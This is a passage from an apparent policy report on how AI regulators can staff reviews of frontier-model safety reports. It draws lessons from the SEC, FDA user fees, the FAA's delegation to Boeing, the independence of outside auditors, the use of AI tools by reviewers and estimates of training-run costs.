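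One of those companies was Enron, an energy trader that went bankrupt in December 2001 after misleading investors about its profits and debts. Beller explains that the division had last finished a review of Enron in March 1999, covering accounts to September 1998. A main criterion for selecting a company was the time since its last review, with a target of three years, so Enron would not have been due on that basis until 30 September 2001. In the meantime, staff screened Enron's share offerings and similar filings but examined only one, in April 2000, and then only the lawyers' opinion that the shares were legal. In August 2001, the division marked Enron's next annual report for a full review because of press reports, but the SEC's enforcement staff began investigating before that report was due.

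The Senate Governmental Affairs Committee's *Report Reveals “Systemic and Catastrophic Failure” of Financial Oversight in Enron Case* (2002) also describes how the SEC set conditions in 1992 when it let Enron use an accounting method that allowed it to inflate its earnings, but nobody later checked whether Enron was meeting them. An AI office that accepts a developer's promise to improve its safeguards will likewise need to set aside hours to check that the developer has done so.

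Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires the SEC to review every listed company at least once every three years. In the 2003 financial year, the SEC reviewed 23 percent of the 12,830 companies it oversaw. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Improved Documentation and Guidance Can Help Strengthen Corporation Finance’s Disclosure Review Program* (2025) found that the SEC was meeting the three-year requirement. The SEC completed 6,695 reviews of annual reports over the 2023 and 2024 financial years and now oversees a little over 7,400 companies, so it reviews about 45 percent of them a year. Most of that increase came from the fall in the number of companies, because the number of reviews a year rose only from 2,975 to about 3,350. AI regulators can expect the number of companies they oversee to rise.

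The SEC does this work with just under 300 people. In the same two years, they also screened 9,531 share offerings, mergers and similar filings, and reviewed 3,352 of them. In all, they complete about 5,000 reviews a year, which leaves at most 90 hours for each if everyone works 1,500 hours a year on reviews alone. The SEC's typical review is therefore closer to the 80-hour review than to the 1,000-hour one. Its staff read a company's entire disclosure only in limited cases. Financial reports are easier to check quickly because an outside auditor has already examined the accounts and they follow detailed accounting standards, while no comparable standards exist for a claim that a model cannot help to build a biological weapon.

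Reviews of this depth find errors. Gunny and Hermis counted 7,386 annual reports that received a comment letter, about 28 percent of their sample. In 303 cases, or 4 percent of those letters, the company had to restate its accounts, which is about one restatement for every 88 annual reports filed. Most letters lead to clearer wording or a promise to improve next year. Some companies are probably more careful because they expect a review.

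The SEC's pace would be too slow for AI. In Gunny and Hermis's sample, the first letter arrived an average of 152 days after the filing. Deloitte's *Comment Letters per Review and Days to Complete a Review* reports that reviews took an average of about 48 days to complete between 2019 and 2023, probably counted from the first letter. If an AI office took 152 days to send its first questions about Mythos 5.1, Anthropic would receive them at the end of January 2027, almost 12 weeks after releasing the next version. A duty to review every developer once every three years would also be too slow, since a developer could release a dozen models in that time.

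### Choosing the reports for full review

Sarbanes-Oxley lists risk factors that the SEC must consider when it chooses companies for extra reviews. These factors include past corrections to a company's accounts, an unusually volatile share price, a large market value and importance to a sector of the economy. An AI office could use similar criteria to choose its 12 reports.

Capability should probably decide which models get most of the full reviews. A model deserves a full review if it is the largest yet, if it is the first from its developer to reach one of the company's own danger thresholds, or if the developer calls an important test result inconclusive. But the office learns about capability mainly from the developer's own report, so a company that tested its model badly would report low scores and make a full review less likely.

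**Reach** covers the number of users and whether anyone can download the weights, since a developer cannot withdraw a model that people have copied. The SEC gives similar weight to size. Gunny and Hermis found that it was more likely to review large companies, although its letters were more likely to lead to a restatement at small and young ones. Favouring large companies is defensible because a serious error at one harms more investors, but an AI office that reviewed only the biggest developers would probably miss those with the least experience of safety testing.

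**Past record** has the best evidence behind it. In Gunny and Hermis's data, the odds that a comment letter would lead to a restatement were about twice as high for companies that had recently announced one. For AI developers, the record would include incidents, late notifications and contradictions between earlier reports. New developers have no record, so the office should review their first reports more closely.

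Random selection is the only criterion a developer can't predict. The SEC's *Filing Review Process* says the division keeps its selection criteria secret to protect the process. Secrecy works less well with only a dozen or two developers, because most can guess whether they are near the top of the list. If the office chose nine reports by judgement and drew three by lot from the remaining 51, each of those 51 would have a 6 percent chance of a full review. The main benefit is that no developer could be sure its report would escape, since three random reviews are too few to measure how common bad reports are. Even if all three were sound, up to 63 percent of the other reports could be seriously flawed at the usual 95 percent confidence level. After four years and 12 sound reports, the limit would still be 22 percent.

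Triage will miss some bad reports however the office chooses. Suppose 5 of the 60 reports have a serious flaw that only a full review would find. An office that picked its 12 at random would find one of the five on average, with a 31 percent chance of finding none. If good criteria tripled a flawed report's chance of being picked, the office would on average find three and miss two.

Enron shows how a sensible rule for skipping reviews can make this worse. An AI office will be tempted to skip a model if it recently reviewed the previous version and the developer describes the new one as a modest update. After several such updates, the model on sale may be very different from the one last fully reviewed. The office could limit this risk by letting each full review exempt only one later version, and by cancelling the exemption after any serious incident.

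The office should also record why it chooses particular reports for extra review. The SEC Office of Inspector General found that only one of the nine industry offices in the SEC's disclosure review programme consistently noted why it had chosen companies for extra reviews. The internal guidance on choosing them had been a draft since 2017 and explained only one of the six statutory factors, market value. Without such records, an office cannot later find out which criteria led it to bad reports and which wasted its time. The records matter more when experienced people leave. During the audit, 27 of the programme's 299 people left or agreed to leave.

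### Staff per supervised firm

Other regulators' staffing offers a rough check on these calculations.

| Regulator | Staff | What it supervises | Staff for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC disclosure reviewers | 299 | Over 7,400 companies | 0.04 |
| EU AI Office, safety unit | about 40 | 12 to 28 developers above 10^25 (estimate) | 1.4 to 3.3 |
| EU Digital Services Act team, April 2025 | 127 | 25 online platforms | 5 |
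| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | about 2,800 | About 95 power reactors, among other things | up to 30 |

The Digital Services Act team is the closest comparison, because it belongs to the same institution and also requests information from large technology companies, negotiates commitments and imposes fines. Euronews (2025) reported that the team had 127 people, about five per platform, and hoped to reach 200, or eight per platform, by the end of 2025. Hiring had taken longer than the Commission expected. At five people per firm, the AI Office would need 60 to 140 people for the developers above 10^25 FLOP in 2026, and at eight it would need about 100 to 220. The 160 that Christoph cites from Pour Demain is within the second range.

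The comparison could understate or overstate the staff needed. A platform is one continuing service, while a developer may release several models a year that each need a review, so the AI Office may need more people per firm. But every platform the Commission supervises has more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, and some developers above the compute threshold have far fewer. The list of platforms also hardly changes. The Commission counted 24 platforms and search engines in December 2025 and added WhatsApp in January 2026, which brought the total back to 25. The number of AI developers above 10^25 could double by the end of 2028, and keeping the same ratio of staff to firms would then require twice the staff.

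The nuclear figure comes from the NRC's budget request (2026), which proposes cutting 196 full-time posts, or 7 percent, implying about 2,800 before the cut. Thirty posts per reactor is too high, since the agency also regulates nuclear fuel, waste and hospitals' radioactive materials. Even half that number would be several times the AI Office's ratio. The agency must approve a reactor before it operates, and it keeps inspectors at the plant. Reactors run for decades, so the inspectors have time to learn how they work. AI developers need no such approval under the EU or state laws, and their models may be on sale for only a few months.

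The nuclear comparison would become more relevant if lawmakers copied that system. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examined seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It found that regimes worked less well when the responsible body lacked authority, resources or expertise. Under the paper's strictest option for protecting AI models from theft and misuse, the government would sort developers by risk, approve their security plans, inspect them in person and try to break into their systems. An office with those duties would need far more people per developer than one that reads reports.

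## Adding capacity through fees, outside auditors, AI tools and shared review

Few reviewing offices could hire the number of staff estimated here within a year or two, even if they had the money. But they can get some of the work done by charging developers for it, relying on private auditors, giving their own staff AI tools or dividing the reading with other governments. Regulators in other industries have used fees and private inspectors for decades, so there is good evidence of how both can go wrong.

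### Fees from developers

Since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies applying to sell a new drug in the United States have paid the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a fee, which the agency spends on reviewers. The fee for a full application began at $100,000 and now exceeds $4 million. The FDA may collect the fees only if Congress keeps up its ordinary funding for drug review, so they cannot simply replace public money. In return, the agency accepted deadlines, initially promising to decide on 90 percent of ordinary applications within 12 months and 90 percent of urgent ones within six.

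The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2002 that the FDA had increased its drug reviewers by 77 percent in the first eight years of charging companies fees. Over roughly the same period, the median approval time for ordinary new drugs fell from 27 months to 14. The extra staff seem to have mattered more than who paid for them. Carpenter, Chernew and colleagues (2003) found that approvals sped up as the FDA gained reviewers, whether the money came from companies or taxpayers.

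Whether the deadlines made drugs less safe is still in dispute. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs approved by the FDA in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. The drugs approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons. Such withdrawals are rare, and the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff replied that they could not reproduce the result from the agency's own records. Carpenter's group corrected errors in its data and, in a longer paper in 2012, again found more safety problems among drugs approved shortly before a deadline.

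The overall record is less alarming. The GAO found that 3.1 percent of new drugs approved between 1985 and 1992 were withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with 3.5 percent of those approved between 1993 and 2000. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster access to drugs saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn caused the loss of at most 56,000. A rush before the deadline may well have harmed some patients even though the law did more good than harm overall.

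An AI office would gain much less from fast reviews than the FDA does. Patients benefit from a faster drug review because they cannot buy the drug until it ends, but AI developers release their models without waiting for approval. A deadline for the final judgement would therefore risk hurried work without the main benefit. A deadline for sending the first questions makes more sense, because the office needs the answers before the next model replaces the one under review. The FDA's own remedy was to allow more time. Since 2012, its review clock for the most novel drugs has started 60 days after the application arrives.

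Fees can also distort an agency's priorities. Congress at first let the FDA spend the fees only on reviewing applications. The GAO found that the agency's other work lost staff while drug review grew. The FDA could not use any of the fees to monitor drugs after approval until 2002. If an AI office charged for each model report and could spend the fees only on reading reports, it would need other funding to investigate incidents.

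New York's law makes covered developers pay for the state's new office. The Department of Financial Services, which hosts the office, already charges banks and insurers for their own supervision. A paper review and one re-test of each new model above 10^26 FLOP would have required 11 reviewers in 2026. At about $320,000 a person, roughly the cost at the UK's AISI, employing that many would cost New York $3.5 million a year. If four to nine developers split this evenly, each would pay between $400,000 and $900,000, or less than 0.2 percent of the $500 million in revenue at which the full duties begin.

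The EU's AI Act has no such charge, but the EU charges the largest online platforms under the Digital Services Act. That fee cannot exceed 0.05 percent of a company's worldwide net income, and loss-making platforms pay nothing. Meta and TikTok challenged it, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's fee decisions because the Commission had set out its method for calculating the fee in the wrong kind of legal act. A fee based on profit would work poorly for AI, since a young developer can train a very large model while losing money. A charge for each new model would match the office's workload more closely.

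With fewer than ten companies paying, each would have more influence over the office than one drug company has over the FDA. Congress must renew the drug fees every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates its performance goals with the industry. A legislature could avoid this by making the AI fee permanent and compulsory, with a formula that doesn't depend on the outcome of any review.

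Fees also don't remove the other obstacles to hiring. The FDA's 77 percent growth over eight years averages about 7 percent a year, while Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that the yearly number of new models above 10^26 will double between 2026 and 2028.

### Who picks, pays and accredits outside auditors

Private firms can pay higher salaries than a government and hire people of any nationality. But their client is usually a developer, so it is difficult to make sure that the firms work for the public.

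| Arrangement | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | Who decides who is qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Developer | Developer | Nobody |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer | The law requires an independent third party |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Developer | Developer | Nobody |
| Proposed federal clearinghouse | Clearinghouse | Developers that opt in | Clearinghouse |
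| Proposed use of federal research centres | Defense Department | Government | Defense Department |
| Boeing's delegates before the 737 MAX crashes | Boeing | Boeing | Boeing, under a federal authorisation |

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pact that six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, relies heavily on outside auditors. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Companies set up internal controls on their models, an internal team checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work, and a board committee receives the findings.

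On 3 December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies will also "aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies have until the end of January to adopt minimum standards for their controls, so some may hire an auditor a month before deciding what standards their controls must meet.

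The accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO* that two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. A developer could even hire the firm that helped design the controls. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from stricter entry rules, but she is right about the gap.

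Of the three states, only Illinois makes an audit compulsory, starting in 2028. In New York, a proposed second version of the RAISE Act would require independent audits by state-licensed firms, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). The state could then withdraw an auditor's licence for poor work, but it would first need people who can recognise poor work.

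*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, a consulting firm, to place evaluators inside Anthropic. When Anthropic announced the arrangement, it said that pooled or government funding would be better. The payment may matter less to Accenture's independence than the rest of the relationship, since the two companies announced a partnership in December 2025 to bring Anthropic's models to Accenture's business clients.

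More than 100 researchers and others signed an open letter about such arrangements, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to have full editorial control, no payment that depends on the findings and no other significant commercial business with the developer. Accenture appears not to meet the last condition. They also want each developer to admit several evaluation organisations and let them publish their disagreements, which would make it harder for a company to rely on one friendly firm.

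The Forum's standard for independence has gaps too. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. It also points out that an evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. The paper's tone is hostile, but both points are hard to rebut in a field where evaluators and developers recruit from the same small group. Even a non-profit that takes no money from developers, such as METR, needs their permission to do its work.

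Financial auditing has had the same trouble. Enron's accounts had passed an outside audit by Arthur Andersen, which in 2000 earned $25 million from auditing the company and $27 million from other work for it. Congress responded by banning auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which registers and inspects audit firms and is funded by a compulsory levy. Even so, in 2023 the board's inspectors judged that 46 percent of the audits they examined lacked enough evidence for the auditor's opinion, although they deliberately pick some of the riskier ones. AI auditors will probably do worse, because they have no inspectors and no detailed standards like those financial auditors have had for decades.

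The most complete proposal for AI is the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). It would create a federal clearinghouse that accredits auditing firms against minimum standards, collects fees from developers that choose to take part, and assigns an auditor to each audit. This goes further than the rules for financial audits, which still let a company choose its auditor. Auditors would have much less reason to soften their findings if developers could not replace them for reporting problems.

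The weakness is that joining is voluntary, so a company that expected an unflattering audit could decline, as it can now decline to give AISI a model. The proposal also relies on private firms partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent. But the government would directly oversee the clearinghouse, so an administration that wanted gentler findings could still put pressure on whoever accredits and assigns the auditors. Illinois could adopt a stronger version, since its audits are compulsory and the state could assign the auditors itself.

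In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 set up a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities, in which the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors, which would avoid developers' money altogether. The agencies that sponsor these centres restrict their outside work, so the centres don't depend on developers for income, and they already have secure buildings and technical staff. But they do depend on the government, so they are less protected against pressure from the White House than from a developer.

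### What the aviation regulator lost at Boeing

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let aircraft makers' employees approve designs on its behalf. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. About 1,500 Boeing employees worked in the unit that held this delegated authority. The FAA office that oversaw them had around 40 staff, about as many as the EU's AI Safety unit.

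One of the new aircraft's systems, MCAS, pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. In the early design it could move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees. Boeing later raised this to 2.5 degrees and extended the system to low-speed flight, where pilots have less time and height to recover. MCAS relied on a single sensor and could activate repeatedly. Key FAA officials did not learn how much Boeing had changed the system, and a Boeing pilot persuaded the agency to leave it out of the pilots' manual. False sensor readings set off MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

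In 2019, a joint review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities found that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently. Delegating work to Boeing had saved the agency labour, but its staff no longer knew enough to tell which of that work needed their attention. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, which a House committee later published, 39 percent of the delegates reported undue pressure and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

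AI auditors would work for separate firms, so a developer would have less power over them than Boeing had over its own employees. But an AI office is otherwise in a weaker position than the FAA was. It receives only a redacted copy of the Illinois audit, and no state can order a model out of use the way the FAA can ground a plane. A developer can also keep training a model after the auditor has tested it, and an office without engineers might not recognise which changes make the earlier tests worthless.

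Congress changed the aviation rules in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual delegates, companies face penalties for interfering with them, and the agency must examine certain assumptions about how pilots will react before delegating work on a critical design feature. A comparable rule for AI would require the office to examine each developer's first model to reach a danger threshold before relying on auditors for later ones.

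The office could also repeat a sample of the auditors' tests. If auditors re-tested all 34 new models forecast above 10^26 in 2028 for four kinds of risk, the office would need about 10,400 hours a year to repeat a tenth of that work and do a paper review of each report in the sample. That would take seven good engineers and scientists, even if the office delegated everything else.

### Whether enough evaluators exist

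The supply of auditors depends on what an audit has to cover. The Illinois audit is mainly a compliance check, and firms that already audit computer security could do much of it with some technical help. Re-testing models is much harder. Reviewing and re-testing those 34 models for all four risks would take about 104,000 hours a year. That would require 69 full-time specialists, equal to about three-quarters of AISI's technical staff.

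Even seventy people may be hard to recruit, because developers, governments and think tanks are all trying to hire them. NTIA's *ecosystem requirements*, part of a 2024 report by the US telecommunications agency, quoted a finding of a "substantial gap" between the demand for experts in responsible AI and the supply. Demand has grown since then. *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want compulsory AI audits. If these audits all became compulsory at once, many would go to firms that had never tested a frontier model.

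Accreditation can help buyers find competent firms, but it doesn't create them. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation runs a scheme, *AI Tester Accreditation*, for companies that test generative AI applications. Testing a chatbot for wrong answers takes different skills from testing whether a model can help build a weapon, so a firm could deserve its accreditation and still lack the skills to audit a frontier model.

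Standards for auditors are also hard to write when nobody agrees on the tests. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that measure what assessors want to measure. The Center's companion piece, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), warns that a badly built assessment system could do more to protect AI companies than people. A developer could use a clean audit from a weak auditor in court, or to persuade officials that they need not look further.

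Contractors may be more useful for building tests than for judging the results. The federal centre CAISSI has worked with Scale AI on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous uses. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best model scored 67 percent. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train their models on them, and that Scale regards the analysis and policy decisions as the government's job.

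This arrangement leaves the judgement with officials and gives them a tool they can use on every developer's models. But the partners were slow, publishing this first test 20 months after they announced their work in February 2025. Scale also isn't independent of the industry, because Meta, which signed the accord, bought 49 percent of the company in 2025. CAISSI can reduce the risk by having its own chemists inspect the questions, which is much less work than writing them.

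### AI tools for completeness checks and judgement

A language model can read a 200-page report in minutes and list where the report covers each item the law requires. It can also compare a new report with the previous one, or look for contradictions like the two different risk ratings in Anthropic's system card. A person can confirm each result by opening the page the model cites. Omissions are harder to check, so someone still has to read a few reports in full to learn how often the model misses something.

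Automating the completeness check would save very little, because checking 48 reports takes only about a quarter of one reviewer's year. Letting engineers use AI to write test code and draft results would save more. Half of the 60 to 120 person-days in a re-test go on preparation and writing up. If AI tools halved that time, the office would save 15 to 30 person-days for each risk area, as much as an entire paper review takes. For 48 models with one risk area each, that equals the work of nearly six reviewers. Nobody has measured this saving in a reviewing office, and the engineers would have to check the code carefully, since an error could make a dangerous model look safe.

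The evidence on judgement is less encouraging. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested models on 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, asking them to choose the better one in each. The best model agreed with the experts' label 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for humans and 50 percent for guessing. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error on the model's score is about 10 percentage points, so it may have done no better than chance.

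Newer models have not closed the gap. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two scored near chance and a third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it. The below-chance score may be bad luck, since the test has so few pairs, but the rerun gives no sign that this kind of judgement improves automatically as models get better at mathematics and programming.

TASTE is only an indirect guide to regulatory review. Its models had to predict which research would be more valuable, a question on which the experts often disagree. A regulatory reviewer checks whether finished tests support a particular claim, which may be easier for a model because much of the evidence is in the report. But a developer has a strong interest in how its report reads, and could keep revising its drafts until the same AI tool flagged no problems.

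Other small studies have found similar results. *rTaste* (2026) gave research agents a recent paper and had them propose cheap follow-up experiments, predict the outcomes and choose among their own proposals. The agents did less well at choosing. It also cites a METR assessment of four leading developers, none of which appeared to leave research agendas or budget decisions to agents, even though they have the best models and strong reasons to save researchers' time.

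*Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tests a task closer to what a reviewing office would do. In a pilot with 54 cases, an AI judge recognised none of the 11 that the researcher had labelled as safety risks. It agreed with the researcher about risk in 72 percent of the cases, but a judge that called every case safe would have scored 80 percent. The AI judge also rated 10 of 11 partial successes as full successes. The pilot is tiny, and one person wrote both the cases and the labels, so other judges might do much better. The result still shows why an office shouldn't accept an overall accuracy figure from a vendor, because serious problems are rare and a tool can score well while missing all of them.

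One regulator, the FDA, gave its staff an AI assistant called Elsa in June 2025, and within two months employees told CNN that it had made up studies. Models have improved a great deal since then, but a false citation in a letter to a developer would still damage an office's authority.

An office also has to decide whose model to use. The strongest ones come from the companies under review, and sending one developer's confidential filing to another developer's servers would be unacceptable. The office could run a model with downloadable weights on its own machines, though the results would be somewhat worse. Before relying on any tool, the office should test it on old reports with known flaws, including some its own staff have planted, and count how many the tool finds. Until a tool does well on that test, the office can use it to suggest questions for reviewers, but shouldn't use it to decide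 which reports skip a full review.

### Sharing reviews between governments

California, New York and Illinois will cover almost the same developers, because their laws use the same compute threshold and revenue test. A paper review of all 17 new models forecast to exceed 10^26 operations in 2026 would take about 3,060 hours, which is enough work for two reviewers. If the three states worked separately, they would need six reviewers in total to learn the same things. Sharing the work would also let each state specialise, so that one could hire a biologist and another a security expert.

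The model reports are public, so the states can already divide up the work of reviewing them. Confidential filings are harder to share. Narayan proposes that New York pass its confidential reports to other states through a platform that financial regulators already use, which would not require new legislation. New York's AI office is well placed to try this because it belongs to the state's financial regulator.

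State financial regulators share sensitive records through the Nationwide Multistate Licensing System, which they use to license mortgage lenders and other firms. A federal law keeps those records confidential when regulators share them, but it covers only officials who oversee mortgage or financial companies. California sends its AI filings to the Office of Emergency Services and Illinois to its emergency management agency, and neither is a financial regulator. Even if New York could send them a report through such a system, the federal law might not keep it confidential.

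Public records laws cause a similar problem. According to Bot Mutiny, New York's incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. But once a copy reaches another state, that state's law applies to it. California exempts the incident reports that developers file there, but a court might not extend this exemption to a document from New York. A developer that feared a leak would probably write its summaries as vaguely as the law allowed, so every state would learn less from them.

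The EU pools expertise through its scientific panel, which can have up to 60 members. The panel adds few working hours, because the members have other jobs. If all 60 gave ten days a year, they would add 4,800 hours, or about as much as three full-time reviewers. The panel is most useful for short, difficult questions, such as whether the results of a virus-design test are evidence about weapons risk.

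National institutes have also tested models together. In November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a first joint exercise on Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in method could change the results. Anyone could download the model, so the institutes had no secrets to protect. In the same period, the American and British institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, with the companies' agreement. A joint test spares a developer from answering the same questions twice and lets each institute catch mistakes in the other's method.

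Secrecy limits how much regulators can share the work of review. The AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with regulators outside the EU only under an agreement that adequately protects it. In the United States, the hacking tests under Executive Order 14409 are classified, so the federal government can't simply pass the results to New York or EU regulators. New York officials may review a developer's claims about a model's hacking ability without knowing that a federal agency has already tested the model.

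Developers could remove much of the difficulty by sending the same confidential filing to several governments at once, so officials would not need to pass it on. The White House could have asked for this in the accord. A state could encourage it by charging a lower fee to developers that agree, because a shared review would cost the state less.

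## What the reporting duties cost companies and researchers

Every developer newly covered by a lower threshold must find people to do the compliance work, often from the same small group of specialists that reviewing offices want to hire. The burden depends on the developer's size, and the price of a training run roughly indicates which developers can reach each threshold.

### The price of a training run

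The European Commission puts the cost of training a model with 10^25 FLOP at "tens of millions of Euros", citing Epoch AI's work from 2024. Epoch AI priced a 10^23 FLOP training run at hundreds of thousands of dollars, using cloud prices from December 2023.

Both figures are easy to update with the formula in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), which divides a run's total FLOP by the operations a chip actually performs in an hour, then multiplies by the hourly rent. Nvidia's H100 can perform at most 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second. Denain and Wu assume that initial training achieves 15 to 35 percent of this on the H800, a version with the same top speed but slower connections. In October 2026, customers paid an average of about $2.74 an hour for an H100, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74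 an Hour* (2026). At these rates, a run of 10^25 FLOP would take 8 to 19 million chip-hours and cost $22 million to $51 million.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Cost of one run, late 2026 | Smallest developers likely to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | $0.2–0.5 million | University groups with a large grant; small start-ups |
| 10^24 | $2–5 million | Well-funded non-profits; start-ups with a few dozen staff |
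| 10^25 | $22–51 million | Start-ups that have raised hundreds of millions of dollars |
| 10^26 | $220–510 million | The largest AI companies |

The older estimates still hold because rents have not fallen much, and some have risen lately. TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* reports that the spot rental price of Nvidia's newer B200 chip rose 28 percent between May and November 2026. Companies that own their chips may pay less than these rent-based estimates suggest. *SB 53 FAQs*, written about an earlier draft of the California law, puts the cost of a 10^26 run in the high tens of millions of dollars, based on the prices of chips, energy and data centres instead of rents.

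A threshold of 10^25 FLOP covers companies well below the top tier. The Chinese start-up MiniMax spent $141 million in a year on computing for research and development, including about $32 million on the final training of released models. A single 10^25 FLOP run would have cost most or all of that $32 million.

A threshold of 10^24 FLOP would also cover non-profit laboratories and some universities. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, trained its OLMo 2 32B model with a little over 10^24 FLOP. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in 2025. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters, and training it on 15 trillion tokens took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, more than half the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

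Open-weight developers, who let anyone download their models, would make up much of the increase at 10^23 FLOP. Of the 81 models that Epoch AI had confirmed above that level in April 2024, 38 had downloadable weights, and the largest of those used 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Even at 10^23, a threshold covers mostly companies. They had built 71 of the 81 models on their own and six with universities, while universities had built two and governments two. The university share may have changed since then.

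### Counting the compute

A developer must first work out whether the law covers it, which can depend on what it counts towards the threshold. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) recommends counting everything a developer spends on a model, including discarded versions and any "teacher" model whose answers help to train the final one. It would exclude models and data that others have released for free, and work done only to reduce risks to society, so that nobody skips a safety test to stay under a threshold. The developer would have to justify each exclusion in an itemised report. The Frontier Model Forum, a trade group of large AI companies, prefers a narrower count that leaves out discarded versions.

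Counting experiments as well as the final training run could greatly increase a model's compute total. Final runs took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024, compared with 12.3 percent at Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. The rest of those budgets covered several models and general research, and experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so the broader count for one model would be much less than ten times the count for its final run alone. But even if the broader count only doubled the total, Apertus would pass 10^25 FLOP.

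A simple counting mistake can make a model appear to pass a compute threshold. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model from the start-up Arcee with 400 billion parameters, of which only 13 billion are active for any one token. It was trained on 17 trillion tokens. The usual rule of six FLOP per parameter per token gives 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP when applied correctly to the active parameters. Using all 400 billion would give 4 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly place Arcee above the EU threshold for systemic risk.

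Counting the compute for a single run on one cluster takes a few days with the cluster's records. It takes longer under Casper and colleagues' rules, particularly when a developer has bought answers from another company's model and must estimate the compute behind them. The rules would allow reasonable estimates for this.

### Published estimates of compliance costs

There seems to be no official estimate of the full cost to a developer of meeting the EU, California or New York duties. An analysis for the California State Assembly calls SB 53 "very light-touch", but that description doesn't quantify the cost.

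The nearest official figure is for a reporting rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, reports that the department expected between zero and 15 companies to spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on it. If 15 companies shared those hours equally, each would spend 333 hours a year, which would cost about $33,000 at $100 an hour, roughly the rate a California study used for lawyers. Under the proposal, companies would submit quarterly notifications and answer follow-up questions within 30 days, so the estimate covers paperwork and leaves out most of the testing and security work.

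Industry groups that would have preferred a lighter rule, including the US Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, objected that 5,000 hours was far too low. Peko Wan, who runs a company that helps shops accept cryptocurrency, suggested a cost of $570,000 to $815,500 a year for each company, at least 17 times the official figure. Her company doesn't build large models, so she has no obvious stake or expertise in the question.

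Rinehart, writing for the free-market American Enterprise Institute, asked three chatbots to play a compliance officer and estimate how many hours compliance would take in the first year. Their answers were 280, 380 and 1,140 hours. He concludes that official figures probably understate costs, but chatbots have no records of actual compliance work, and one of the three estimates was below the official one. His better evidence is a 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office, which found that one agency had underestimated the cost of its paperwork by as much as $270 million, while another had overestimated the time its paperwork took by more than 12 million hours.

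Estimates for the EU as a whole are even less useful here because they cover AI systems in general. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites figures of up to €400,000 for complying with the AI Act, or 17 percent of development costs. For a 10^25 run, 17 percent would be $4 million to $9 million, but the time needed to write a framework doesn't rise in proportion to the computing used to train the model.

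### An estimate task by task

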